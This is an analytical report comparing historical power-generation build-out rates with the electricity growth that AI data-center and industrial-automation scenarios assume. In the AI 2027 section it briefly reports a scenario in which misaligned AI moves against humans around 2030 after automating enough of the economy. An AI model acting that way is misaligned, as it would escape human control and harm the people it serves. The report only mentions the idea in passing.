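# How fast power generation has been built, and what that implies for energy growth driven by AI

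## How the speed of a power build-out is measured

Electricity supply grows when new power plants open faster than old ones close. World supply has grown slowly and fairly steadily, by about 2.7% a year over the decade to 2024, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey by the energy think tank Ember. In some scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), supply grows many times faster, because AI data centers use a great deal of power and machines that could do most human work could presumably build power stations too. Past and current build-outs, such as France's reactors in the 1980s, China's coal plants in the 2000s and the solar panels going up today, provide a check on these scenarios.

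If a scenario requires electricity supply to grow faster than it ever has in any country, whoever proposes it should explain how that could happen. Vinichenko, Jewell and Jacobsson (2023), in *Historical diffusion of nuclear, wind and solar power in different national contexts*, apply this reasoning to climate scenarios, using the records of 67 countries that produce over 95% of the world's electricity. They argue that unprecedented growth is possible but takes unusual effort or a new mechanism, and that anyone projecting it should say what the mechanism is. In an AI scenario, the mechanism could be automated factories and construction crews. Whether these would allow faster growth depends on what limited growth in the past.

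A *physical limit* comes from nature, such as the sunlight that falls on a hectare, the ore in the ground, or the energy a plant must produce to make up for the energy used to build it. Money and labor do not remove it. A *limit of institutions or supply chains* comes from permits, turbine factories, trained welders and grid connections. It can slow construction for years, but people can loosen it with capital or new laws, and robots might loosen it too. A *record set by demand* is the most that anyone had reason to build, so it is not a limit on how fast people can build.

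American power generation grew slowly from 2004 to 2024 because demand did, so its growth does not show how fast the country could have built. According to Haver Analytics' *The Power of AI*, American generation rose 9% over those twenty years, from 4,233 to 4,632 terawatt-hours, while Chinese generation rose from 2,203 to 10,087. Once American demand picked up, supply grew by about 3% in both 2024 and 2025, and each year's growth was roughly equal to six or seven years at the old pace. China's growth also partly reflects how much power one economy wanted over one period, so it may not show the fastest possible build-out either.

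A growth rate alone does not show whether supply or demand limited a build-out. Long delivery queues and rising prices suggest that suppliers were working at full capacity, while idle factories suggest a shortage of customers. Timing also helps to identify the limit. In 15 of the 20 countries where Vinichenko and colleagues measured nuclear growth, the fastest phase fell in the late 1970s or the 1980s, after the oil crises had given governments a strong reason to build. This suggests that motive mattered a great deal, but it does not show how much faster those countries could have built with a stronger one.

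### Power, energy and doubling time

Power is a rate and energy is an amount. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of power. A plant that runs at 1 GW for every one of the 8,760 hours in a year delivers 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), of energy. *Nameplate capacity* is the maximum power that a plant can produce, and its *capacity factor* is its actual yearly output divided by what it would produce at full power all year. So:

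delivered energy (TWh per year) = nameplate capacity (GW) × 8.76 × capacity factor

The world average capacity factors in Vinichenko and colleagues are 79% for nuclear, 22% for wind and 11% for solar. Regional averages range from 44% to 85% for nuclear and from 10% to 17% for solar. Estimates also vary by source, and pv magazine's *Solar and wind generation will soon pass nuclear and hydro* (2024) gives 74% for nuclear. For solar capacity, some countries report the direct-current rating of the panels and others report the alternating-current rating at the grid connection. The direct-current rating is typically 1.2 to 1.3 times larger for the same plant.

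The formula helps catch mistakes. Haver Analytics estimates that about 150 GW of new Chinese reactors could add nearly 1,500 TWh a year, but they would generate only 1,314 TWh even if they ran at full power all year. At the world average capacity factor, they would generate about 1,040 TWh.

If supply grows by a fraction *g* each year, it stands at (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size after *t* years. The doubling time follows from setting that expression equal to two:

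doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

The denominator, ln(1 + *g*), is the continuous growth rate. The last column below applies each rate to the world's electricity supply in 2025.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years | Addition in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times | 950 TWh |
| 7% | 10.2 years | 2.0 times | 2,200 TWh |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 times | 4,800 TWh |
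| 41% | 2.0 years | 31 times | 13,000 TWh |
| 100% | 1.0 year | 1,024 times | 31,800 TWh |

A small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in a long projection. pv magazine equates solar growth of 22% a year with a doubling every three years, but 22% gives a doubling time of three and a half years, and a three-year doubling needs 26%. Starting from 1,500 TWh, nineteen years of growth leads to about 66,000 TWh at 22% and about 121,000 TWh at 26%, a difference of almost twice the world's current electricity use.

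### The size of today's systems

The baselines come from Fulghum and colleagues. Average power in the table is simply yearly energy divided by 8,760 hours.

| | Electricity in 2025 | Growth on 2024 | Added in the year | Average power | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 31,779 TWh | 2.8% | 849 TWh | 3,630 GW | 3.9 MWh |
| China | 10,573 TWh | 5.0% | 503 TWh | 1,210 GW | 7.5 MWh |
| United States | 4,536 TWh | 3.0% | 131 TWh | 520 GW | 13.1 MWh |

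Ember calls these figures demand, but it calculates them as gross generation plus net imports, so they also work as figures for supply. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, counts consumption more narrowly, and its *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) gives a lower total of 28,600 TWh for 2025. The 11% gap between the two totals equals nearly four years of growth at the current pace, so taking a starting point from one source and an end point from the other would substantially overstate or understate how much was built. For the United States, the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* gives growth of 2.1% in 2025, compared with Ember's 3.0%.

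Official forecasts already include data centers, and their growth rates are close to the top row of the doubling table. The IEA expects world demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. Through 2030, it expects annual growth of 3.6% worldwide, 4.9% in China and nearly 2% in the United States, where data centers account for about half of the increase. At 3.6% a year, world supply would double in about twenty years.

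### One hundred gigawatts of solar and of nuclear

If the United States opened 100 GW of solar panels and 100 GW of reactors in the same year, the two build-outs would be equal in nameplate capacity. At world average capacity factors, the panels would generate 100 × 8.76 × 0.11 = 96 TWh a year and the reactors 100 × 8.76 × 0.79 = 692 TWh. The panels would add 2.1% to the national supply of 4,536 TWh, and the reactors 15.3%. With some 346 million Americans, that is about 280 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person from solar and 2,000 from nuclear.

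The world average slightly understates the output of American solar panels. According to Ember, 274 GW of US solar, measured in direct current, generated 389 TWh in 2025, which works out to a capacity factor of about 16%. At that rate, 100 GW would generate 142 TWh, or 3.1% of national supply, and the reactors would still generate nearly five times as much.

If the same plants were built in China, still using the world averages, the panels would add 0.9% of supply and the reactors 6.5%. The reactors would add 490 kWh per person, a quarter of the American figure, but their share of supply would fall by only a little more than half. Americans use far more electricity each than Chinese people do, so a per-person measure makes the same addition look bigger in America than a share of supply would.

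Real build-outs show the same reshuffling. The first three rows of the table come from Vinichenko and colleagues, and the bottom row comes from Fulghum and colleagues. The first two rows are medians across countries of the fastest growth each technology reached. To find that growth, Vinichenko and colleagues fitted S-curves, which start slowly, steepen and then level off, and took the slope at the steepest point. Where growth was still accelerating, they used the average of the latest three years.

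| Measure | Nuclear | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy added per year, as a share of national supply | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Capacity added per year, in megawatts per TWh of national supply | 3.3 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| Years to spread from two countries to twenty | 23 | 15 | 10 |
| Energy added worldwide in 2025 | 35 TWh | 205 TWh | 636 TWh |

Nuclear is faster by the measure in the top row and slower by all the others. Advocates of either technology could therefore present a correct number as the speed of deployment, and this is more or less what they did.

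### The dispute between Cao and Lovins

Cao, Cohen and colleagues (2016) claimed in a *Science* policy article, *China-U.S. cooperation to advance nuclear power*, that low-carbon power had grown fastest during the scale-up of national nuclear programs. Their evidence was a chart of the yearly increase in electricity per person in each country, with nuclear programs at the top. Amory Lovins, co-founder of the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, objected in a letter, *Nuclear power* (Lovins, 2016), which *Science* printed with a reply of the same name by Cao, Cohen and colleagues (2016).

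Lovins, Palazzi and colleagues made a fuller criticism two years later in *Relative deployment rates of renewable and nuclear power* (2018). They argued that worldwide data show renewables adding output faster than nuclear "does or ever has", and that the opposite result came from a "peculiar per-capita metric" and cherry-picked countries and data. They also objected that such comparisons leave out the years of institutional preparation before a reactor project and the risk that the project fails. In Solar Builder's *RMI* (2018), Lovins conceded that the per-person measure might be useful for comparing countries, though not technologies.

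He was right on that point. A 1 GW reactor adds about 870 kWh a year per person in a country of eight million people, but only about 5 kWh in China. The larger figure shows how much one small country took on relative to its population, and has little to do with how fast the world's reactor builders could work.

The choice of years also affects the comparison. In the Sustainability by Numbers article *Can solar and wind ever match the rollout rates of nuclear power*, data scientist Hannah Ritchie notes that Cao's chart averaged solar and wind over 2004 to 2014, when solar in particular had barely started. She redid the chart with data to 2023. By then, several countries had added more than 300 kWh per person a year from solar or wind over five years, well ahead of most nuclear programs of the 1970s and 1980s, but none had matched France and Sweden in their nuclear years. Globally, both solar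 and wind were growing faster than nuclear had in the 1980s, even per person.

Solar's lead over nuclear has since become much larger. Ritchie puts the peak of global nuclear growth at 40 kWh per person in a year, while Ember's figures for 2025 imply about 77 kWh per person for solar.

Vinichenko and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Lovins to the size of the electricity system. The world's supply in the early 2020s was two and a half times what it was in the mid-1980s, so the same number of terawatt-hours was a proportionally larger expansion back then. They calculate that nuclear at its fastest added 1.4% of world supply a year, compared with 0.5% for solar in the data they had. But over the three years to 2025 solar added an average of about 480 TWh a year, or roughly 1.5% of world supply, which puts it level with nuclear or slightly ahead. The global figures therefore no longer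 support Cao's claim. It still holds for individual countries, where no solar or wind program in the Vinichenko sample comes near the French maximum of 9.8% of national supply in a year.

Lovins also relies on capacity, although he acknowledges in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Essay about nuclear energy versus renewables omits crucial fundamentals* (2026) that a kilowatt of nuclear capacity produces several times the output of a kilowatt of solar or wind. He argues that renewables add a hundred times more capacity than nuclear each year, and that nuclear contributes less than one percent of the growth in global electricity. Renewables' lead is much smaller when measured in delivered energy, though still very large. Solar and wind together grew 24 times as much as nuclear in 2025, and nuclear's 35 TWh increase equalled about 4% of the growth in demand.

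### Which measure suits a scenario test

Capacity in gigawatts is the right unit for questions about factories, ports, materials and crews, because they have to handle every panel and turbine however much electricity it later produces. The absolute number of terawatt-hours added per year measures what the world's energy industries have delivered. Growth per person is a fair measure of national effort as long as people do the building, but it would lose most of its meaning if machines did. Percentage growth makes newer technologies look better than established ones. Solar output grew by 30% in 2025 and nuclear output by 1.3%, but on an S-curve the percentage is highest near the start, when the amounts are trivial.

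The best measure for testing an AI scenario is delivered energy as a share of the existing system. Vinichenko and colleagues prefer this to scaling by population or GDP because it tracks how quickly clean power can replace fossil fuels. This report uses it because growth in AI scenarios is stated or implied as a yearly percentage of total supply, which is the same unit. If American supply grew by 15% a year, for example, it would need another 680 TWh in the first year. That would take about 100 GW of reactors at the world average capacity factor, or about 480 GW of solar panels at the American average, equal to three quarters of the solar capacity installed worldwide in 2025. The required 15% can also be compared directly with France's 9.8%, without correcting for population, decade or type of plant.

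Build-out rates, measured as a share of supply, are higher in small systems than in large ones, partly because a small country can buy its equipment abroad and the world as a whole cannot. Vinichenko and colleagues found that in systems above 1,000 TWh, roughly the size of Japan's, wind and solar had each added less than 1.1% of supply a year. The records of large countries and regions are therefore better benchmarks for the United States, China or the world. A new source may also replace an old one without increasing total supply. In China in 2025, clean generation grew by 561 TWh and demand by only 503 TWh, so fossil generation fell. A scenario in which total generation grows should therefore be compared with the record for total supply as well as the record for the technology it relies on most.

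Lovins's complaint about preparation time also applies whichever denominator is used, because a plant adds no terawatt-hours to the count until it first runs. A country could spend eight years on permits, designs and foundations and then expand its supply by 10% a year. Its measured growth rate would be high, but the power would come too late for a scenario that needs it within three years.

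## The energy growth that AI scenarios assume

As long as people do the physical work, AI adds to electricity demand mainly through data centers. In most forecasts to about 2030, meeting this demand would add less than 1% a year to world electricity supply. If machines could build factories, mines and power stations without human labor, the whole economy might grow much faster. Some researchers expect it would then double about every year, which might require electricity supply to grow by closer to 100% a year.

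### Data centers to 2030

Gartner (2026), a market research firm, expects the world's data centers to use 565 TWh in 2026, up 26% from 447 TWh in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the same forecast puts AI servers at 175 TWh, up 84% from about 95 TWh. The extra 80 TWh is 0.25% of the world's 31,779 TWh of electricity. AI servers can nearly double their consumption in a year because they started from 0.3% of the total and because some of their power comes from existing plants, so their growth rate isn't evidence of how fast power stations can be built.

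The longer forecasts look similar. IEA's *Energy supply for AI* projects that generation for data centers will rise from 460 TWh in 2024 to just over 1,000 TWh in 2030. That is about 14% growth a year, but it adds only 90 TWh a year, or 0.3% of world supply. In 2035, generation for data centers reaches nearly 2,000 TWh in the agency's highest case, Lift-Off, and 790 TWh in its lowest. The gap between them is less than a year and a half of world supply growth at the 2025 pace.

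A forecast in gigawatts can look more alarming than one in terawatt-hours even when the two imply similar energy use. Gartner expects data center power demand to rise from 104 GW in 2025 to 290 GW in 2030. Running at 104 GW all year would use 911 TWh, about twice Gartner's figure of 447 TWh for energy use, so the average draw must be about half the stated power. At the same ratio, 290 GW would use about 1,250 TWh, not far above the IEA's main case. Most of the AI forecasts below are also for peak power, so converting them to energy as if every data center ran at full power all year gives an upper bound.

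The best-known technical forecast for the United States is *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research group Epoch AI. It starts from training runs, the months-long computations that produce new AI models. The largest runs each drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025, and the computation per run had been growing 4.2-fold a year. *Scaling Intelligence* assumes that each year hardware will become 33% to 52% more efficient and runs will get 10% to 20% longer, which spreads the energy over more time. After adjusting for both, the power needed per run grows 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. The paper forecasts 1 to 2 gigawatts per run by 2028 and more than 4 gigawatts by 2030.

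All American AI data centers would grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW over the same five years, or by about 9 GW a year. Each year's addition would use at most 79 TWh annually, which is 1.7% of national electricity supply. At full power, 50 GW of data centers would use nearly 10% of the country's electricity. EPRI puts the 2030 total at over 5% of the country's generating capacity, a lower share because American plants on average run well below capacity.

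*The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes faster growth. It models an investment boom that lasts two years (like the dot-com boom), five years (like the spread of the personal computer), or at least eight years (like the Second Industrial Revolution). In the longest boom, the power needed for generative AI in the United States grows from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030, an average increase of 13 GW a year, or up to 2.6% of national supply. The later years are much harder than the average because gross additions rise from 3 GW in 2024 to 39 GW in 2030, although some of the new equipment replaces worn-out chips. CSIS concludes that the money and the chips are probably obtainable and that power is the most serious constraint.

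American electricity supply grew by 131 TWh in 2025. Meeting the EPRI forecast would take about 60% of an increase that size every year, and meeting the CSIS forecast would take nearly 90%, leaving the rest for all other new demand, such as electric cars and factories. Growth of 4% or 5% a year would be a large change for American utilities but still slower than China's average over the past two decades.

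### AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes far more dramatic progress in software, with AI systems taking over most AI research during 2027, but its power projections are fairly modest. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that AI data centers worldwide will need 15 GW in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027. The 33 GW added in 2027 would use at most 290 TWh a year, or 0.9% of world supply. About 50 GW of the 2027 total would be in the United States, a level the EPRI forecast reaches three years later. Even so, *Compute Forecast* projects that total American generating capacity will grow by only about 2% a year, from 1.28 to 1.35 TW.

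So far this path looks plausible. Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 TWh in 2026, which is an average of 20 GW. Dean's 29 GW is a peak figure that also covers cooling and other equipment.

After 2027, the scenario requires much more from industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. That would require machines that can run and repair power stations, but not necessarily many more power stations.

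Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much larger forecast in 2024 in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated the growth of training computation at roughly threefold a year. The largest cluster of linked AI chips would need 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. All AI together would use the equivalent of 5%, 20% and 100% of American electricity production in those years. He thought natural gas could supply the 100 GW cluster and that the harder part would be building enough turbines.

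The last step in that forecast, from 20% to 100%, would add 3,400 TWh in two years. World supply would have to grow by 1,700 TWh a year for this step alone, twice as much as it grew in 2025. Aschenbrenner was extrapolating worldwide investment and used American production for comparison, so the new plants could be spread over many countries. If they were all in the United States, national supply would have to grow by well over a third in the first year.

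Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026, 5% of the 4,250 TWh he used for American production, is about 210 TWh. That is fairly close to Gartner's forecast of 175 TWh for AI servers. But Gartner expects growth to slow to 47% in 2027, when AI servers would use 258 TWh. Their consumption would have to more than triple in a year to reach Aschenbrenner's 850 TWh in 2028.

The 100 GW cluster looks much less likely. EPRI expects the largest training runs to need just over 4 GW in 2030, and IFP, another Washington think tank, puts the largest clusters at about 5 GW based on American companies' plans. Much of the difference comes from efficiency. Aschenbrenner assumed that computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, would draw 1 kilowatt through 2030. CSIS expects that figure to fall to about 250 watts by then, which would cut the same cluster's power demand from 100 GW to 25 GW.

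Companies' targets fall between these forecasts. The EPRI white paper lists a 1.2 GW site that OpenAI planned to build in Abilene, Texas, by 2026, and a Meta campus of more than 2 GW in Louisiana. In 2024 Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation Energy, said he had heard that OpenAI's Sam Altman was discussing five to seven data centers of 5 GW each. Seven would total 35 GW and, at full power, use almost 7% of American electricity. Such targets are weaker evidence of how much power companies can get than of how much they want. According to The Information, power for the most ambitious sites is coming online much more slowly than the announcements suggested.

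### Growth after physical work is automated

AI could also raise energy use by making people richer. *The Rise of AI*, a study by the National Center for Energy Analytics, argues that this increase will be far greater than the energy AI itself uses. How much greater depends largely on whether AI can do physical work, not just office work.

romeo (2025), in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a personal scenario on the forum LessWrong, imagines a fairly gradual change. World output grows by an average of 6% a year to 2032, and China ends up with 200 million robots and makes another 100 million a year. If each robot drew 500 watts around the clock, a year's production would use about 440 TWh, slightly less than China added to its supply in 2025. The robots' own consumption would therefore be manageable. The mines, smelters and factories they worked in could need far more.

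The leading American AI company in this story has computing capacity equal to 400 million H100s by early 2033. At the efficiency Dean projects for 2027, that would take 220 GW. If efficiency kept improving by 26% a year and the company replaced all its old chips, it would take about 70 GW. American companies in the story struggle to expand the power supply at home, and by 2028 they build more computing capacity abroad.

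Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect much faster growth. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, they estimate that robots able to make more robots would at first double in number in about a year or less. Eventually the doubling time could fall to weeks or days. These estimates are for robots and allow only a loose inference about electricity, because there are so few robots today that their number could double many times before they added much to electricity demand.

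The stage before full automation poses a more immediate problem for power supply. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers better and moving office workers into manual jobs. They do not say how long this would take. Factories could hardly raise output this much without more power. If electricity use rose in proportion to output, supply would have to grow by 26% a year for a tenfold increase over ten years, or by 58% a year over five.

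In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) calculates from American industrial statistics that a fully automated economy, already rebuilt around robots, could double its output about every year. Doubling would take 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output, and closer to two years if it gave up fossil fuels. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and then again in another two, because the power system is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand.

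The first of Binder's doublings requires growth of 19% a year, about twice the French nuclear record of 9.8%. In the United States, that would mean adding about 860 TWh of annual generation in the first year. This would take about 600 GW of solar panels, nearly as many as the whole world installed in 2025. The second doubling requires growth of 41% a year.

### What a one-year doubling would take

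If the world's electricity supply doubled in one year, it would grow by 31,779 TWh. Supply grew by 849 TWh in 2025, so the world would have to build about 37 times as much:

31,779 ÷ 849 ≈ 37

Demand grew more in 2021, when it rebounded after the pandemic, than in 2025. But even if the largest annual increase on record were twice the 2025 figure, the ratio would still be about 19. At world average capacity factors, the extra supply would take about 4,600 GW of reactors or 33,000 GW of solar panels. That much solar capacity is roughly fifty times what the world installed in 2025.

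The table puts the forecasts on the same scale. Continuous power is average output, so nameplate capacity would have to be larger. The data center rows show the growth that AI or data centers alone would cause, as a share of 2025 supply. For Binder, the power and energy columns are averages over each doubling, and the last column is the compound rate.

| Forecast or scenario | Area and period | Continuous power added per year | Energy added per year | Yearly growth in supply |
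|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | World, 2025 | 97 GW | 849 TWh | 2.8% |
| IEA, main case | World, 2024–2030 | 10 GW | 90 TWh | 0.3% |
| IEA, Lift-Off | World, 2024–2035 | 16 GW | 140 TWh | 0.4% |
| Dean | World, 2025–2027 | 24 GW | 206 TWh | 0.6% |
| Situational Awareness | World, 2028–2030 | 194 GW | 1,700 TWh | 5% |
| Actual growth | US, 2025 | 15 GW | 131 TWh | 3.0% |
| EPRI | US, 2025–2030 | 9 GW | 79 TWh | 1.7% |
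| CSIS, longest boom | US, 2024–2030 | 13 GW | 117 TWh | 2.6% |
| Binder, first doubling | US, four years | 129 GW | 1,134 TWh | 19% |
| Binder, second doubling | US, two years | 518 GW | 4,536 TWh | 41% |
| One-year doubling | World | 3,630 GW | 31,779 TWh | 100% |

An industrial explosion could begin with a few years of fairly ordinary growth in total electricity supply before the power industry had to build faster than it ever has. Suppose an automated sector used 1% of the world's electricity and doubled its use every year, while everyone else's consumption stayed the same. It would need another 1% of today's supply in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third, which utilities might manage without doing anything very unusual. It would need another 8% in the fourth year and 16% in the fifth. The fifth-year increase would be well above the French maximum, and it would have to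 happen across the whole world at once.

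## The fastest growth of whole national electricity systems, and China's coal boom

The last time American electricity use doubled in about four years, the pace of Binder's first doubling, was between 1902 and 1907. The country started from 6 TWh a year, about as much as it now uses in twelve hours. Larger systems have grown more slowly, but the fastest of them grew roughly 8% to 12% a year for a decade or longer, several times the world's present rate.

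The table lists some of the fastest peacetime expansions in order of the system's starting size. The American figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, which covers 1902 to 1970. The South Korean figures come from *Korea, Republic of*, a country profile by the International Atomic Energy Agency, except for the 1961 starting point, which is the sales figure in The Korea Times' *Power industry laid a solid foundation for growth* (2010). China's figures are the Haver Analytics totals. The rest come from *Elektroenergieerzeugung*, a table of electricity generation in an East German statistical yearbook.

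| System and period | Start (TWh) | End (TWh) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, 1950–1960 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 24.9% | 3.1 years |
| Bulgaria, 1950–1960 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 19.3% | 3.9 years |
| South Korea, 1961–1970 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 23.1% | 3.3 years |
| United States, 1902–1912 | 6.0 | 25 | 15.3% | 4.9 years |
| Romania, 1960–1970 | 7.7 | 35 | 16.5% | 4.6 years |
| South Korea, 1970–1980 | 9.2 | 37 | 15.0% | 4.9 years |
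| South Korea, 1980–1990 | 37 | 108 | 11.2% | 6.5 years |
| Soviet Union, 1950–1960 | 91 | 292 | 12.3% | 6.0 years |
| South Korea, 1990–2000 | 108 | 266 | 9.5% | 7.7 years |
| Japan, 1960–1970 | 115 | 351 | 11.7% | 6.2 years |
| United States, 1946–1956 | 276 | 689 | 9.6% | 7.6 years |
| World, 1950–1960 | 957 | 2,304 | 9.2% | 7.9 years |
| China, 2004–2024 | 2,203 | 10,087 | 7.9% | 9.1 years |
| World, 1960–1970 | 2,304 | 4,908 | 7.9% | 9.2 years |

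Growth in five-year bursts was a little faster. American electricity use grew by 18.8% a year from 1902 to 1907 and by 9.9% from 1946 to 1951. In Japan, use per person rose by 12.6% a year from 1965 to 1970, according to IndexMundi's *Japan*, which republishes IEA data, and total use rose slightly faster because the population was growing. China's average covers twenty years, and growth was probably much faster at the start, at 10% a year or more, since it had fallen to 5.0% by 2025.

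Some countries sustained fast growth for decades. American electricity use grew by an average of 8.6% a year from 1902 to 1970, through the Depression and two world wars, and South Korean generation grew by an average of 11.9% a year from 1970 to 2000.

### Why small systems grow faster

Albania quadrupled its electricity generation between 1950 and 1955, from 21 to 85 gigawatt-hours a year (*Elektroenergieerzeugung*, Statistisches Jahrbuch der DDR, 1967). That added an average output of 7 megawatts, which one small dam could supply. Iceland's generation rose by 29% in 1973 alone, but the increase averaged just 59 megawatts.

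A single large power plant can multiply a small country's electricity supply. A 1 GW reactor running at the world average capacity factor generates 6.9 TWh a year. That would have increased Iceland's 1972 supply almost fivefold, but it would add only 0.15% to US supply today. Doubling US supply would take about 655 such reactors. South Korea's supply grew 23% a year between 1961 and 1970, yet the total increase was slightly less than one such reactor's annual output.

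Imports helped too. South Korea was short of capital and relied heavily on foreign technology and equipment, so it used commercial loans and grants to build large oil-fired plants, according to Yim, Jung and Park's history of the national grid, *National Power Grid Development Project for Stable Power Supply* (2012). Its orders were tiny by world standards. South Korea added 28 TWh in all of the 1970s, about what the world added every five or six weeks in the first half of that decade.

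Growth rates declined partly because electricity systems got bigger, so a given annual addition was a smaller percentage of the total. Hannah Ritchie finds in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* that the country added only about 40 TWh a year in the 1950s and 1960s, when electricity growth was 8% to 10% a year. From the 1970s to the 1990s it added closer to 100 TWh a year, yet the growth rate fell from 3% or 4% to about 2%.

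A system's size doesn't fully explain how fast it grows, though. World electricity supply grew by 9.2% a year in the 1950s, almost as fast as South Korea's in the 1990s, even though the world started from a base nine times larger and had no outside supplier of equipment. Equipment makers in the industrial countries must have expanded along with their customers.

### What ended the American, Japanese and Korean booms

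In the 1950s American households bought many more appliances and air conditioners, and rural electrification was nearly finished. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The last great electrical buildout and our future*, generating capacity grew by 9.5% a year and generation by just over 8%, while electricity became cheap. This suggests that builders were keeping ahead of demand and could have built faster.

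The same decade contains a fairly close precedent for AI data centers. The American nuclear industry, mainly the government's uranium enrichment plants, used 3.8 TWh in 1950 and 60.7 TWh in 1956, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Its share of national electricity use rose from 1% to 9% in six years, and the industry accounted for about a fifth of the total increase. The Bureau refined its series in 1955, so these shares are approximate. Everyone else's use still grew by about 8% a year. A new kind of customer with very large plants and government backing therefore expanded without depriving the rest of the country of power, at least in a system that was already growing fast.

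Growth in US generation stopped abruptly with the oil crisis. Generation was 1,864 TWh in 1973 and 1,870 TWh in 1974, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2004). Growth then recovered, but it averaged only 3.5% a year over the five years to 1978. In absolute terms, growth hardly slowed after the first shock. The country added about 96 TWh a year from 1975 to 1978, compared with 95 TWh a year from 1965 to 1970 in the *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). Higher prices and weaker demand had ended the exponential trend without any obvious loss of capacity to build.

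Japan was much more exposed to the price of oil. Oil produced 17% of its electricity in 1960 and 73% in 1973, according to IndexMundi. Generation fell by 1.7% in 1974, after more than two decades of growth at around 10% a year. By 1977 electricity use per person was 9% above its 1973 level, about as much as it had previously risen in a single year.

South Korea also depended on oil and went through the same crisis, but its generation quadrupled over the 1970s. The government curbed the construction of oil-fired plants and turned to nuclear power and coal, as Yim and colleagues recount. The most likely reason for the difference is that Koreans still used so little electricity, 240 kWh per person in 1970 compared with 3,251 kWh in Japan. A price shock that leads a rich country to economize may do little to reduce demand in a country where factories and households are getting their first reliable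 supply.

Korea's percentage growth in electricity generation slowed gradually as the base grew and people's needs were closer to being met. From 2000 to 2012, generation rose by 5.6% a year, about half the rate of the 1980s, but the yearly addition was 20 TWh, up from 2.8 TWh in the 1970s.

### How China built its coal plants

China's expansion is the most useful case for AI scenarios, because it started from a system about half as large as America's is now and because coal supplied just over half of the increase in generation. Coal generation rose from 1,722 TWh in 2004 to 5,828 TWh in 2024, according to Haver Analytics. If new coal plants ran half the time, that growth would have required building an average of 47 GW of them a year for two decades, not counting replacements for old plants.

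The latest wave of construction began with power shortages in 2021 and 2022. Coal prices rose and supplies were disrupted just as emissions standards tightened and the economy recovered from the first phase of the pandemic, according to Engineering News' *China's commissioning of coal power at 9-year high in first half*. Drought then cut hydropower. The Independent's *Why China is building so many coal plants* reports that some factories halted production and one city imposed rolling blackouts.

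A lack of coal plants may not have been the problem. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group in Helsinki, argues in *Built to peak* that the main cause in 2021 was an inflexible power system. But the government signaled that it wanted more coal plants, and the provinces, which have the authority to approve them, responded quickly. They permitted more than 100 GW, or about two plants a week, in both 2022 and 2023, according to CREA and Global Energy Monitor (2025), which tracks power plants around the world.

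The permits led to new power stations over roughly three years. More than 97 GW started construction in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *China and India account for 87% of new coal power capacity* (2025), which attributes this to established permitting procedures, strong local power companies and reliable investment. Another 83 GW started construction in 2025. China also brought 78 GW into operation that year, its highest total in a decade, and 30 GW more in the first half of 2026.

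The number of plants under construction gives a rough idea of how long each one takes. Qin and Shearer (2026), in *Built for backup, contracted to run*, count 204 GW under construction in the middle of 2026. About 87 GW had opened over the previous twelve months. If plants kept entering and leaving construction at that pace, each would spend a little over two years there:

204 GW ÷ 87 GW per year ≈ 2.3 years

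The real figure varies because some projects stall and construction starts have been uneven, but it fits the gap between the permits issued in 2022 and 2023 and the openings in 2025 and 2026.

Large, similar units help make this possible. The Independent reports that more than 50 of the units that opened in 2025 had a capacity of at least 1 GW, compared with fewer than 20 a year over the previous decade. Each unit is a set of one boiler and one turbine, so China's manufacturers had to more than double their deliveries of the largest sets within a few years. They apparently did so without delaying the program.

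Even so, 78 GW of coal is a modest addition to a system of China's size. Running half the time, it would generate about 340 TWh a year, or 3.2% of national supply. China added 543 GW of capacity of all kinds in 2025, most of it wind and solar, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026).

### More plants, running less

China built its new coal plants when there was little demand for their power. Coal generation fell by about 1% in 2025 as clean power grew by more than demand. It rose by 3.4% in the first half of 2026, but coal capacity rose by 6%, to 1,263 GW. The average plant produced 46% of its maximum output in those six months, the equivalent of 1,998 hours at full power. Qin and Shearer expect utilization to fall to about 42% by 2030 if every plant now permitted or under construction opens and coal generation stays at its 2025 level.

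Companies keep building coal plants partly because the rules protect their income. In 2026 coal generators still have to sell 60% to 70% of the previous year's output through annual contracts, and qualifying plants receive at least 165 yuan a year per kilowatt of capacity just for being available. Companies retired only 2.7 GW of coal capacity in the first half of the year.

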